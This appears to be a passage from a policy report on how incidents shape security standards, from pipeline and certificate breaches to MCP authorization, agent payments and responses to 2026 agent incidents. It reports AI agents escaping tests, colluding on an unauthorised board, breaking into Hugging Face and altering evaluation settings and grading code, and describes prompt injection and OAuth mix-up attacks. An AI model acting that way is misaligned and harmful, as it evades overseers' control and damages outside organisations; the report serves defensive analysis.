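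TSA could act in 19 days because it didn't need a new law. DHS's *Ratification of Security Directive* (2021) cites a statute that lets the agency skip notice and public comment when transport security requires immediate action. Congress gave TSA this power when it created the agency after the September 11 attacks, so the authority for the directive came from the response to an earlier disaster.

Much of the content also predated the attack. TSA's *Security Directive Pipeline-2021-01* (2021) required operators to compare their practices with the agency's voluntary 2018 guidelines, which it had updated in April 2021, a month before the attack. Operators had 30 days to report any gaps and how they would close them. They also had to name a cybersecurity coordinator who could be reached at any hour, and to report incidents within 12 hours of identifying them. The attack led TSA to make its advice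 an obligation, which is roughly what we would expect if incidents only set the timing of standards.

Complying with the order cost little, which probably helped too. In July 2021 TSA issued a second order that required specific technical measures. Operators complained that it was too rigid, and a year later the agency rewrote it to focus on the results they had to achieve.

Permanent rules have taken far longer. The emergency orders expire unless TSA renews them, and DHS recorded further renewals in 2024. In June 2026 the Congressional Research Service's *Cybersecurity* (2026) still listed TSA's permanent rule as a proposal.

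A wider reporting law moved just as slowly. Congress passed it in 2022, partly because of Colonial and the earlier SolarWinds attack, in which intruders reached government networks through a software update. It requires operators of critical infrastructure to report serious incidents within 72 hours and ransom payments within 24. These requirements apply only once CISA has written the detailed rule, and CISA missed its statutory deadline, according to SC Media's *CISA to finalize critical infrastructure cyber incident reporting rule in September* (2026). On 28 September, Poireault reported that important details were still uncertain, in *US: Critical Infrastructure Braces for New Cyber Reporting Rules* (2026).

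Both responses followed the same attack. TSA already had the power it used, and it needed to direct only the operators it had designated as critical. CISA had to write a rule for an estimated 300,000 organisations and consult them first.

### DigiNotar: a draft rulebook and a new idea

A certificate authority is an organisation that vouches for websites by signing their certificates. In the summer of 2011 an intruder broke into DigiNotar, a Dutch certificate authority, and issued hundreds of false certificates, including one that worked for Google's sites. Somebody used that certificate to intercept connections from about 300,000 internet addresses, nearly all in Iran. DigiNotar discovered the intrusion in July but kept quiet. The public found out at the end of August, after an Iranian user reported a warning from Google's Chrome browser, which had its own list of genuine keys for Google.

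Browser makers decide which certificate authorities their software trusts, so they could act against DigiNotar without new powers. They removed it within days, and it was bankrupt by 20 September. The forgery mainly harmed Iranian users, who had no contract with DigiNotar and no influence over it. But the forgery also threatened Google's own service and the credibility of every browser, so the companies that could act had their own reasons to do so.

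One of the two standards that followed was a common rulebook from the CA/Browser Forum, in which certificate authorities and browser makers agree on requirements. The Forum published a draft for comment in April 2011, before the DigiNotar break-in. It adopted the rules that November, and they took effect in July 2012. The breach may have hurried the final agreement, but it can't be why the Forum started writing the rules.

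The other was Certificate Transparency, which Google engineers Ben Laurie and Adam Langley proposed in November 2011. A certificate authority submits each new certificate to public logs, which return signed receipts. The browser rejects a certificate without enough receipts, and website owners can search the logs for certificates they never requested. An intruder can still obtain a false certificate, but using it against such a browser risks exposure.

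For this to work, the log's operator must not be able to remove an entry secretly. The log combines the fingerprints of its certificates in pairs and keeps pairing the results until one fingerprint represents the whole log. Changing any certificate changes that final fingerprint. Checking that a certificate belongs to a log of *n* certificates requires only about log₂ *n* other fingerprints, or about 30 for a billion certificates.

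The IETF published the design in June 2013, and Chrome required it for all certificates issued after April 2018. This history is harder to reconcile with the claim that incidents only set timing, because no finished proposal seems to have existed before the DigiNotar breach. The mathematics dated from 1979, but the idea of using it to watch certificate authorities developed around the time of the breach. DigiNotar probably influenced the standard's content as well as its timing.

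### Mirai: no draft and no one in charge

In September and October 2016, attackers used a program called Mirai to take over hundreds of thousands of cameras, home routers and video recorders. Mirai tried about 60 common factory usernames and passwords, such as "admin" with "admin". The attackers then used the devices to flood targets with traffic. On 21 October they hit Dyn, which answered DNS queries for Twitter, Netflix and many other sites, and millions of people could not reach those sites.

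The remedy was already known, since Visa had told merchants in 2000 to replace default passwords. But no widely accepted standard applied this to household devices, and no regulator or network had clear power to impose one on their makers. Like the owners of the hijacked home computers Anderson described, people who bought the cameras often noticed nothing, so they had little reason to demand better ones.

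Britain published a voluntary code for such devices in October 2018, and the European standards body ETSI turned it into a full European standard in June 2020. California's law against shared default passwords took effect in January 2020. A similar British law began to apply in April 2024, more than seven years after Mirai, even though the rule is simple enough to explain in one sentence. The British law carries fines of up to £10 million or 4% of worldwide revenue.

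### Equifax: drafts without agreement

Equifax collects information about people's debts and sells it to lenders. In May 2017 intruders entered its systems through a flaw that already had a CVE number and a patch, and copied the personal details of about 147 million Americans. Equifax announced the breach on 7 September. It was a strong candidate for a focusing event under Birkland's definition because it was sudden, harmful and known to everyone at once.

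Members of Congress had been introducing general data security bills since at least 2005. They disagreed about whether a federal law should override stricter state laws and whether victims should be able to sue. The breach settled neither dispute, and no general law followed.

Officials did act after the Equifax breach and, as with Colonial, they did so where they already had power. In 2018 Congress made it free for people to freeze their credit files, and New York extended its cybersecurity rules to credit bureaus. The Federal Trade Commission could sue Equifax under existing law, and in 2019 the company agreed to pay at least $575 million to settle with federal and state authorities. In 2021 the Commission also tightened its security rule for financial firms, which it had begun to review in 2016.

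| Incident and response | Authority before the incident | Draft before the incident | Who bore most of the loss | Time to a requirement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colonial, pipeline order | TSA | Yes, voluntary guidelines | Colonial and drivers | 19 days |
| DigiNotar, common rules | Browser makers | Yes | Iranian users | About 10 months |
| DigiNotar, public logs for all certificates | Browser makers | No | Iranian users | Over 6 years |
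| Mirai, device passwords | No clear authority | No common draft | Attacked websites and their users | Over 3 years in California, over 7 in Britain |
| Equifax, general federal law | Only Congress | Yes, but disputed | Consumers | None |

The two fastest responses had an authority and a draft. The Equifax case suggests that a draft helps little when the people who must approve it disagree. The size of the loss explains much less, since the breach with the most victims produced no general law. It seems to matter more whether someone with the power to act is also hurt or embarrassed. But these are only four incidents, chosen because people already talk about them, so the pattern could easily be a result of how they were chosen.

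### Incidents missing from the histories

Anyone who writes the history of a standard starts with one that exists and looks back for a cause, which leaves out incidents that led to nothing. Balleisen and colleagues say they deliberately studied cases in which some change usually followed, because they wanted to know how it happened. They name mass shootings in the United States and Hurricanes Katrina and Sandy as possible examples of crises without significant new regulation. Birkland also concedes that researchers tend to pick fields prone to disaster.

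An invented example shows how misleading this can be. Suppose someone follows 1,000 industries for two years and records which ones have a serious breach and which adopt a security standard. For an industry with a breach, they count only a standard adopted afterwards, while for the others they count one adopted at any time in the two years.

| | Adopted a standard | Did not | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
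| Serious breach | 10 | 90 | 100 |
| No serious breach | 18 | 882 | 900 |

The full table shows that a breach was neither sufficient nor necessary for a standard, since ninety breaches led to no standard and eighteen standards appeared without a breach. But industries with a breach adopted standards five times as often as those without one, 10% against 2%, which suggests that breaches did matter. Histories that cover only the ten cases where a standard followed a breach make breaches look decisive, but nobody can calculate either percentage from those cases alone.

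A standard can also follow an incident by coincidence. If large incidents occur at random in a field, twice a year on average, the chance of at least one in the year before any given date is 1 − e⁻², or about 86%. Most standards in that field would therefore come within a year after a large incident, even if incidents had no effect on them.

Salt Typhoon, a Chinese espionage campaign against American telephone companies, is a current example of an incident that could be left out of histories of security standards. It became public in 2024. The Federal Communications Commission ordered carriers to secure their networks in January 2025, then withdrew the order that November. Starks (2026), in *Bipartisan Senate leaders introduce bill to bolster telecom cybersecurity*, reported in September that two senators had introduced a bill to create a group that would write voluntary security practices.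 If the bill fails, few people writing about telecom standards will have reason to mention Salt Typhoon.

### Evidence that would separate the claims

TLS 1.3 and the NIH rules show that standards can arise without an incident, but an incident may still usually be necessary before anyone imposes a penalty. To test this, we would need a list of all the requirements in a field, including those that get little attention. Ohlrogge did something close to this for financial laws.

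To test whether an incident is enough to produce a standard, researchers would need a list of incidents chosen without looking at what followed. They would have to set the threshold in advance, such as every breach that exposed more than ten million people, and then count how many led to a requirement within five years. Otherwise, someone who thinks incidents are enough could always dismiss a counterexample like Equifax as the wrong sort of breach.

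The timing claim is the hardest to test, because nobody can observe when a standard would have arrived without the incident. Schedules and drafts published before the incident can help. Researchers could check whether the standards body finished ahead of its schedule, and compare the draft with the final text. Close agreement between the texts would suggest that the incident mainly affected timing, while a new central requirement, such as public certificate logs, would suggest that it also affected the content. For AI agents, the useful drafts are those published before the incidents of July 2026.

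## Specifications for agent login, permissions and payments since 2024

Engineers published rules for agent login long before July 2026. The most complete record is for MCP, whose authorization rules have changed four times since Anthropic released the protocol in November 2024.

The first version of the Model Context Protocol (MCP), described in its *Overview* (2024), left authentication and authorization out of the core specification and let each client and server agree on their own method. This made more sense at the time, because the designers had in mind a single AI application talking to a server program on the same computer, as Jaiswal (2026) explains in *MCP 2026-07-28*. Login became essential when companies began to put MCP servers on the internet.

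| Revision | Main change to login | Older work behind it |
|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | A full authorization framework based on OAuth | PKCE, a protection for sign-in codes (2015) |
| June 2025 | Each token names the server it is for | Resource Indicators (2020) |
| November 2025 | A client identifies itself with a published web document | An IETF draft, not yet an RFC |
| July 2026 | The client checks which authorization server replied | Issuer identification (2022) |

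The latest changes to MCP authorization contain no fundamentally new concepts, as Yoshiyuki Tabata acknowledges in the Agentic AI Foundation's *Authorization in MCP 2026-07-28*. Most of the remedies were already in print when Anthropic released MCP, but its maintainers took 20 months to adopt them.

Anthropic gave the protocol to the Agentic AI Foundation in December 2025. The foundation is part of the Linux Foundation, a non-profit that hosts shared software projects, and its first members included OpenAI, Google and Microsoft. Rivals can therefore build on MCP without a competitor controlling it. Worries about such control contributed to the failure of Sender ID. But the foundation cannot punish a company that runs a server without login. Model Context Protocol (2026) announced a milder form of pressure. A proposed change now needs a matching test before it becomes final, and the project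 grades its official software libraries on those tests. A good grade shows that a library can follow the rules, but a company using it may still leave authorization off.

### One hotel booking, step by step

Suppose Maria asks her agent to book a room through a hotel site's MCP server. Under the July 2026 version, the login works like this:

1. The agent's client asks for a room without a token. The server refuses and sends the address of a file that names its authorization server.
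2. The client looks up that authorization server and records its name. It identifies itself with a web address where its maker has published its details, including the return addresses it uses.
3. The client makes up a secret and computes a fingerprint of it. It then opens Maria's browser at the authorization server, passing along the fingerprint and the name of the hotel server.
4. Maria signs in and approves the request. The authorization server sends her browser back to the client with a one-time code and its own name.
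5. The client compares that name with the one it recorded. If they match, it exchanges the code and the secret for an access token.
6. The client repeats its request with the token. The hotel server checks that the token names it, then books the room.

The March 2025 revision introduced the core of this exchange. It used a method called PKCE, in which the secret and its fingerprint make a stolen code useless to anyone without the secret. But that revision also treated the hotel's server as the issuer of tokens, so its operator had to do a job that many companies had already given to a separate login system. Parecki (2025), an OAuth specialist who worked on the text, listed separating the two roles among the main changes in the June 2025 revision.

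The June revision also tied each token to one server. Without that restriction, a malicious restaurant finder that Maria had connected to her agent could use the token it received to access her mailbox if both services trusted the same authorization server. Model Context Protocol (2025) explained that the change was meant to prevent malicious servers from obtaining access tokens.

The November 2025 revision of MCP changed how a client identifies itself to an authorization server. Traditionally, a developer registers a client by hand with each authorization server, which is impractical when hundreds of clients may connect to thousands of servers. MCP had therefore recommended dynamic registration, in which a client registers itself automatically. But an attacker can also register a client this way, using a return address he controls, and send a user a link to sign in. The user sees a genuine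 sign-in page and approves, and the authorization server sends the authorization code to the attacker.

With a published document, the authorization server fetches the return addresses from the client maker's website, so an attacker can't pose as a well-known client and add his own address. He can still publish a document on his own domain, and Maria may approve his client without reading the name on the approval page. The July 2026 version deprecates dynamic registration but keeps it working for now, because many authorization servers don't support the replacement.

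The comparison of names in step 5 prevents a "mix-up" attack. In this attack, Maria connects her agent to a malicious server whose authorization server belongs to the attacker. When her browser arrives, the attacker redirects it to her mail provider's genuine sign-in page. Maria approves, and the mail provider returns a code to her client. The client treats the code as if it came from the attacker's authorization server, so it sends both the code and the secret there, and PKCE no longer protects the code.

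Researchers at the University of Trier published this attack in 2016, and the IETF published the remedy in 2022. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) specification describes the attack as a bigger risk for MCP than for ordinary OAuth, because one MCP client connects to so many servers. The fix is still incomplete because authorization servers *should* send their name but don't have to, and MCP lets the client proceed if a server neither sends its name nor advertises that it will.

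### Published flaws and real leaks

Researchers' findings explain more of these rules than losses do. One example is CVE-2025-6514, a flaw in mcp-remote that an attacker could trigger by hiding commands in the address of the sign-in page. JFrog (2025), the security company that found the flaw, rated its severity 9.6 out of 10. GCVE's *CVE-2025-6514* (2025) records that CISA's assessment on the day of publication listed no exploitation. Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* now forbids clients to open such addresses through the computer's command shell. The rule fits this flaw closely, though similar cases may also have prompted it.

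According to UpGuard, the project management software company Asana released its MCP server on 1 May 2025 with a bug that could let users see another organisation's tasks, comments and files. Asana found the bug on 4 June and told customers on 16 June. Security Boulevard's *SaaS Security Alert* (2025) reported that the bug affected about 1,000 customers and that no outside attacker caused it.

Parecki publicly argued for the main change in MCP's June revision in April, before Asana had released its server. The idea therefore predated the leak, although the revision came out two days after Asana told its customers about it. Neither the March rules nor the June ones would have prevented the leak, because the fault was in how Asana's code separated customers' data after they had logged in.

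In September 2025 researchers found that postmark-mcp, a package that let agents send email, was secretly copying every message to its developer, who had added the line that did this after fifteen harmless versions. Auth0's *Model Context Protocol Nov 2025 Specification Update* (2026) explains that the protocol's November revision requires a client to ask for consent before it installs or runs a server on the user's computer. This helps against servers installed without the user's knowledge, but it would have done little here, because people had installed postmark-mcp deliberately and the harmful line came in an update.

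In June 2025 Willison (2025) described a published prompt injection attack on the MCP server of Atlassian, whose software many companies use for customer support. An outsider files a support ticket containing planted instructions. When an employee asks an agent to handle the ticket, the agent follows those instructions with the employee's permissions and copies internal data into the ticket, where the outsider can read it. Login rules don't stop this attack because every access token used in it is valid.

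OWASP's list of the ten main risks for agent applications, published in December 2025, ranks this kind of attack first and calls it "agent goal hijack". Misuse of tools is second, and abuse of identity and privilege is third. The other seven are tampered components, unexpected code execution, poisoned memory, insecure messages between agents, cascading failures, misplaced human trust and rogue agents. MCP's login rules mainly address abuse of identity and privilege, but they also limit the damage from the first two risks.

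The list is voluntary, and it appeared after researchers had demonstrated many of the attacks it describes. It could still become binding later. In 2004, PCI DSS cited web application guidelines from OWASP, a volunteer group, and card assessors then checked compliance with them.

### Servers that skip the rules

*A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence on use. The researchers searched the internet and confirmed 7,973 live MCP servers. Of these, 40.55% exposed their tools with no authentication, 29% used a fixed key or token, and 30.45% used OAuth. The first figure probably overstates the danger, because most of the open servers the researchers sampled were tests or demonstrations. One exception let anyone who connected query more than 5,000 customer records, with names, addresses and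 phone numbers.

The researchers then tested 119 of the OAuth servers in detail and found at least one flaw in each. On 114 of them, anyone could register a client with any return address, which permits the attack on Maria described above. That high share partly reflects the sample, because the team could test only servers that offered dynamic registration. On 81 of the 119, a client could omit PKCE or use a weaker form of it. This result is more telling, because MCP had required clients to use PKCE since March 2025. Many authorization servers didn't require it, so an attacker could leave it out. Like a bare DMARC record, such a server appears to follow the standard but doesn't provide the protection.

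Developers have reasons to do the minimum. Model Context Protocol (2026) reports that authorization takes up most of their integration time. New revisions are also slow to reach products. In January 2026, Stack Overflow's *Is that allowed?* (2026) described the June 2025 version as more widely implemented than the November version. Anthropic reports that monthly downloads of MCP's development kits quadrupled in 2026, which means many developers were starting out while the rules were still changing.

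MCP's authorization rules came before any large recorded theft that they would have prevented, but their adoption resembles DNSSEC's more than TLS 1.3's. The companies that make popular agents could raise adoption quickly by refusing to connect to servers that fail basic checks, much as Gmail refused unauthenticated mail.

### Drafts at the IETF and the OpenID Foundation

MCP specifies how a client connects to a server, but not how a service should recognise a particular agent or how one agent should pass its authority to another. The IETF and the OpenID Foundation, which writes standards for signing in across websites, are working on these questions, but none of the work described below is finished.

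Anyone can submit an individual draft to the IETF. If a draft's name begins with "draft-ietf", a working group has adopted it, but it may still change completely or never become an RFC.

| Work | Purpose | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AIMS | Manage the identities of AI agents | Draft adopted by the WIMSE working group |
| AAuth (Hardt) | A new protocol for agent authorization | Individual draft, and an input to OpenID Foundation work |
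| AAuth (Rosenberg and White) | An extension of OAuth | Individual draft |
| OAuth tokens with signed requests | Make stolen tokens useless | Individual draft |
| Web Bot Auth | Let websites verify automated visitors | Working group, still writing |
| AUDIT | Trace what agents did and for whom | Exploratory session |

WIMSE stands for Workload Identity in Multi System Environments, where a workload is a running piece of software. Companies already need to know which of their programs is calling which, and AIMS applies WIMSE's work on this problem to agents.

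*Do We Need New Protocols, or Better Architecture?* (Flanagan, 2026) points out that two proposals share the name AAuth by accident. Dick Hardt, who edited the OAuth 2.0 specification, proposes that an agent have its own cryptographic identity and sign its requests. Jonathan Rosenberg and Pat White's draft addresses cases where an agent cannot show the user a sign-in page, such as when a customer phones a bank's automated agent. It lets the agent collect identifying details in conversation and exchange them for a limited token, with safeguards in case the model invents the details. The two drafts hardly compete, so both could succeed.

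Most OAuth tokens work for anyone who steals them, a weakness that signed requests address. *OAuth Is Asking What Authorization Needs to Become* (Flanagan, 2026) compares such tokens to cash. In August 2025 attackers stole tokens belonging to Drift, an AI chat product for company websites, and used them to copy customer records from more than 700 organisations' Salesforce accounts, without needing to deceive Drift's model. If each request had also required a signature made with a secret key that the attackers did not have, the stolen tokens alone would have been useless.

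The IETF had already published a method for this, called DPoP, in September 2023. The draft that the OAuth group discussed in September 2026 would do the same job with a general standard for signing web requests. So the remedy existed before the loss but was not being used. A second remedy may help if developers find it easier to adopt, but it could also give them a reason to wait.

With Web Bot Auth, an agent's operator publishes a public key and signs each request the agent makes to an ordinary website, much as a domain signs its mail with DKIM. *W3C, IETF, and the Emerging Shape of AI Standards* (Flanagan, 2026) still described this as work in progress in October, but OpenAI had begun to sign its ChatGPT agent's requests in 2025. A valid signature would show the hotel that the visitor is OpenAI's agent, but not that Maria had asked for a room.

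That gap was part of the reason for AUDIT (Agent Use of Delegation and Interaction Traceability), a "Birds of a Feather" session at the IETF's November 2026 meeting in San Francisco. The IETF uses these sessions to find out whether a problem deserves a working group. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) has made a modest start on traceability. Its *Key Changes* (2026) sets common labels that let a company link the records of one request as it passes through several systems, but the labels don't prove who authorised the action.

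### An agent that creates a subagent

Maria's agent may create a subagent to search for hotels while it looks for trains. Flanagan (2026), in *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?*, reports that a joint session of the OAuth and WIMSE groups discussed whether an identifier stands for a piece of software or for one running copy of it. The difference matters with subagents because a thousand copies of the same program may be working for a thousand people, and each copy may start several more.

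The easiest solution is for the agent to pass its own token to the subagent. The subagent can then do everything the agent can, including reading Maria's mail, and the hotel's logs don't distinguish between the two. If the subagent opens a web page with planted instructions, the attacker gains all those permissions.

It would be safer for the agent to get a second, narrower token through token exchange, which has been part of OAuth since 2020. The agent presents its token to the authorization server and requests another that covers only hotel searches. The new token can record the whole chain, in which the subagent acts for the agent and the agent acts for Maria. However, under the standard, a service must base its decision only on Maria and the current actor, and anyone in between is listed just for information. A hotel therefore can't use this mechanism to refuse a request on the grounds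 that an untrusted agent appears in the middle of the chain.

Spending limits are harder to pass on to subagents than permissions to read. Suppose Maria lets her agent spend €400, and it starts two subagents, each with a token that permits up to €400. Together they can spend €800 without either exceeding its limit. The agent could give each of them €200, but then neither could book a room for €250. A server could instead keep a running total, but every hotel, railway and bank would have to check it before taking a payment.

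Delegation is also harder between companies. If another company runs the hotel search, it may have no reason to accept a token from Maria's authorization server, and cancelling her permission must also cancel every token derived from it. Zhou and colleagues note that the OpenID Foundation lists repeated delegation, and narrowing permissions at each step, as unsolved problems.

A complete chain also creates a privacy problem. Flanagan describes someone whose agent must find a flight that suits her medical condition and gets her to a job interview without her employer finding out. If every service receives the full record of who asked for what and why, companies can combine those records into a detailed picture of her life. An airline needs very little of the chain to sell a ticket, although an investigator would want all of it after a theft.

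### Agent payments

If the contract view is right, rules for agents should come early where agents pay by card, and they did. Mastercard announced Agent Pay and Visa announced Intelligent Commerce in April 2025. Google announced its Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) in September, and Visa added the Trusted Agent Protocol in October. No large recorded theft through an agent's card payments preceded these announcements.

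The card networks' schemes replace a customer's card number with a token that belongs to one agent and can carry limits on its use, so a thief who copies the token can't simply use it in another program. Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol also has the agent sign its requests, so shops can distinguish it from the bots they normally try to block.

AP2 focuses on proving what the customer agreed to. In its first version, the customer signs a digital record called a mandate. If the customer is present at the purchase, the mandate lists the exact item and price. If the agent is to buy later, the mandate states the customer's conditions, such as a hotel in Lyon for two nights at no more than €400. The seller and the bank can check the signature, which becomes invalid if anyone changes the mandate afterwards.

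These schemes are still separate, as the card networks' security programmes were in 2001. The FIDO Alliance's work on agent standards might produce a common one. The announcements don't show how many purchases agents make under each scheme, and pilot projects are poor evidence of general use.

The PCI Security Standards Council has moved more slowly. Revilla explains that the council's March 2025 guidance on AI covers how assessors may use AI tools in their audits, but not agents that run inside a payment system. PCI DSS divides access between human users and service accounts, and an agent fits neither category well. Revilla's worst case is an agent on an employee's own laptop with the employee's keys and an open connection to the company's internal network. He recommends giving each agent its own machine and accounts, and requiring a person to confirm every action that changes data.

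Mastercard itself thinks that separate measures by individual companies are not enough. In March 2026, *Before the music stops* (Ohanian and Fanning, 2026) called for globally harmonised security standards. The paper responded to OpenClaw, a free agent introduced in late 2025 that runs constantly on a person's own computer and can read messages, decide what needs doing and act with little supervision. Researchers had already found hundreds of malicious add-ons for OpenClaw, some of which installed password-stealing software.

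To illustrate the danger, the two Mastercard executives imagine an agent that reads a corrupted web page while looking for a hotel and sends a large sum to an unknown digital wallet. Mastercard has a commercial interest in making people comfortable with agents that shop, but this example counts against the contract view. A transfer from a bank account or cryptocurrency wallet may not go through a card network, in which case Mastercard's rules would not apply. Better security for card payments could push thieves towards such transfers.

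### Who pays when an agent buys wrongly

No general rule yet determines who bears the loss. In the United States, a cardholder owes at most $50 for unauthorised use of a credit card. But a purchase counts as authorised if whoever made it had the cardholder's actual, implied or apparent authority. Lawmakers wrote this with people in mind, such as a relative who borrows a card. Maria gave her agent authority to buy something, and a bank could argue that this covers the agent's mistakes.

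| What goes wrong | Who probably pays under US credit card rules | What a signed limit would add |
|---|---|---|
| A thief copies the agent's payment token and uses it | The shop or the issuer | Proof that Maria approved no such purchase |
| The agent books the wrong city | Maria, unless the hotel gives a refund | Little, if her conditions didn't name the city |
| The agent pays €520 when Maria allowed €400 | Unclear | Proof that it exceeded her permission |
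| Planted text makes the agent buy gift cards | Unclear | Proof that she had asked for something else |

In ordinary online sales, the shop usually bears the loss from fraud unless the card issuer has checked that the cardholder is present, for example by sending a code to her phone. An agent that buys while the cardholder is asleep can't pass that check in the usual way. The card networks could settle many of these cases by making the shop bear the loss if it accepted an order without a valid mandate, a rule similar to the one for chip cards.

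This would still not cover the wrong-city error, where the shop did nothing wrong and the company behind the agent was best placed to prevent the mistake. Card contracts traditionally bind banks and shops, not the makers of shopping software. But Visa and Mastercard both vet agents before admitting them to their schemes, so they could require the companies behind those agents to accept some of these losses as a condition of entry. An agent that logs in to a shop with Maria's password and types in her card number would avoid that condition.

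## What governments and laboratories did after the agent incidents of 2026

In July 2026, AI agents belonging to OpenAI broke into another company's systems during a test. The break-in was sudden and harmed an identifiable company, so it comes close to Birkland's idea of a focusing event. It is also easier to study than most disasters because public records from the first half of the year show what governments were already planning for agents.

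### Plans and laws before July

In January 2026 NIST's AI centre asked the public how to secure AI agents. According to the law firm Pillsbury (2026), the centre wanted to hear about weaknesses specific to agents, human supervision, safe development, and monitoring and incident response. In February the centre started an AI Agent Standards Initiative to support industry-led technical standards. Pillsbury expected the initiative to cover misuse, compromised agents and "unintended autonomous actions". The kind of failure that occurred in July was therefore on the agenda five months earlier, although nothing in it suggests that anyone expected agents to break into another company.

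The concept paper on agent identity by Booth and colleagues appeared at about the same time, with comments due by 2 April. Pillsbury told its clients that none of this work was binding, but that NIST's frameworks often influence what government buyers and financial supervisors expect. NIST held its workshop on AI incidents on 14 May because the White House's AI Action Plan had called for bringing AI into incident response. The plan was published in July 2025, so that work began a year before the break-in.

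California already had a binding rule in SB 53, a law in force since 1 January 2026. It requires developers of the most capable models to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an authority within 24 hours. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation from the largest developers.

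SB 53 defines these incidents narrowly. Loss of control of a model, or theft of the model itself, counts only if somebody dies or suffers bodily injury. Harm from a "catastrophic risk" also counts, but the threshold is more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. The last category covers a model that deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls, but only outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour, and only if the deception materially increases catastrophic risk. An agent that enters a company's systems and copies data without injuring anyone could normally fit only this last category, and even that would be open to dispute. New York's RAISE Act, which the governor signed in December 2025, allows 72 hours for reports but does not take effect until January 2027.

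In Europe, the standards bodies CEN and CENELEC were drafting prEN 18282, a cybersecurity standard for the AI systems that the EU's AI Act classes as high-risk. Following such a standard is voluntary, but once the European Commission has formally accepted it, companies that follow it are legally presumed to meet the matching requirements of the Act. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) reports that prEN 18282 was still a working draft early in 2026 and had not yet gone out for public comment.

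Nannini and colleagues expect the standard to address where a company enforces an agent's permissions. Suppose a shop's agent may refund up to €100. If that limit exists only in the model's instructions, a customer may find wording that gets the model to ignore it. If the payment system itself rejects larger refunds, such refunds fail even if the model is hijacked. They favour the second arrangement. However, CEN and CENELEC wrote their January draft before the main surveys of attacks on agents and OWASP's list of agent risks appeared, so it reflected neither.

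Many agents will also fall outside the standard. An employer's agent that ranks job applicants is high-risk under the Act, but Maria's travel agent probably isn't. CEN and CENELEC hoped to finish their most delayed drafts in the last quarter of 2026. Companies now have less reason to hurry, because a July amendment postponed the duties for high-risk systems until December 2027 at the earliest (The National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026).

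### The break-ins at Hugging Face and OpenAI

OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, while OpenAI was testing their hacking skills. The attack lasted several days. Two staff members of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, then investigated it with a contractor from Redwood Research, another AI safety group. They spent six days on site at OpenAI, according to InfoQ's *Independent Investigation of Hugging Face Incident Reveals How Agents Collaborated and Behaved* (2026).

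METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart communicated on an unauthorised message board. About 700 of them joined the attack. Their main motive seemed to be finding out how OpenAI scored the test rather than stealing the answers. No outsider had planted an instruction, so a defence against prompt injection would not have removed the cause.

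On 19 July five agents, building on the work of others, ran commands on OpenAI's own research computers. They changed evaluation settings and retrieved private grading code, according to OpenAI's account, quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI #195* (2026).

*Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems* (Johnson, 2026) names Anthropic, Google and Meta among the other companies whose models left test environments that summer and hacked real organisations. Many of the companies' own researchers thought hundreds or even thousands of similar escapes might have happened. In September, OpenAI and Anthropic admitted that the incidents had gone further than they first reported (Kobie, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic admit rogue AI agents did more than first thought*). Any count of these incidents is therefore provisional, and they may have begun before July.

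### Control incidents and near misses

The most detailed government response is NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response*, published on 16 October 2026. The agencies wrote it mainly for organisations that train or test highly capable agents on long tasks with little supervision, though they say it may also apply to companies that deploy such agents. It contains ten voluntary practices in five stages.

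| Stage | Practices |
|---|---|
| Prepare | 1. Technical controls; 2. Staff and organisational readiness |
| Detect | 3. Monitoring for unexpected activity; 4. Checking and securing the monitors |
| Respond | 5. Collecting and analysing evidence; 6. Stopping the activity |
| Recover | 7. Strengthening containment before agents resume work |
| Report | 8. Coordinating with affected parties; 9. Notifying government; 10. Sharing information publicly |

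The practices concern control incidents, meaning significant breaches of an operator's limits that nobody directed. Limits can be implicit, so an operator need not have anticipated every forbidden act. An incident doesn't have to affect an outsider or involve hacking. The agencies' examples include moving physical equipment and making payments without authorisation.

An incident is a control incident if an AI system caused it, and a cybersecurity incident if a computer system or its data was the target. The Hugging Face break-in was a control incident for OpenAI and a cybersecurity incident for Hugging Face. When agents ran commands on OpenAI's research computers, they caused a control incident with no outside victim.

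A near miss is an event that created a foreseeable or imminent risk of a control incident but didn't become one. Some invented cases show where the boundaries are.

| Event | Probable classification |
|---|---|
| A test agent finds an open route to the internet, and an engineer closes it before the agent goes through | Near miss |
| An agent with a limit of €400 pays €520 for a room because nothing cheaper is left | Control incident, if the overspending is significant |
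| Planted text in an email makes an agent forward its user's mail to a stranger | Neither, because an attacker directed it |
| A criminal orders his own agent to break into a clinic | Neither, because its operator directed it |

The agencies deliberately exclude attacks. They count actions caused by prompt injection, or by a back door hidden in a model, as "instructed", and existing security guidance already covers much of the response to attackers. This distinction helps engineers choose a remedy, since training a model to ignore strangers' emails will not stop it from leaving a test environment by itself. It is less helpful on the first day of an incident, when the operator may not know whether anyone directed the agent. The six agencies led by the Australian Signals Directorate had already warned that a hijacked agent's log entries look legitimate.

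The practices and their announcement also describe control incidents inconsistently. The announcement, published four days later, describes them as significant actions with real-world impacts that are "outside of the user's intent" (NSA, 2026). A hijacked agent's actions would meet that description, although the practices exclude them. A breach that had no effect outside the laboratory might not meet it. Two laboratories using different descriptions could have the same events and publish different totals. Makers of vulnerability scanners had a similar problem before CVE gave software flaws common names.

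### Technical controls and AI monitors

Much of the first practice is ordinary security advice. NIST, NSA and CISA tell laboratories to give agents only the access they need, and to send any necessary network traffic through a monitored gateway, if possible to a short list of approved addresses. Other items closely match the events of the summer. The agencies tell laboratories to discard a test environment after one use where they can, restrict communication between agents to intended channels, and look for places where an agent could leave something behind for later. They also tell laboratories to assume that agents will often find and exploit mistakes in the setup, because an engineer can't rely on a badly configured gateway going unnoticed when hundreds of capable agents are probing it.

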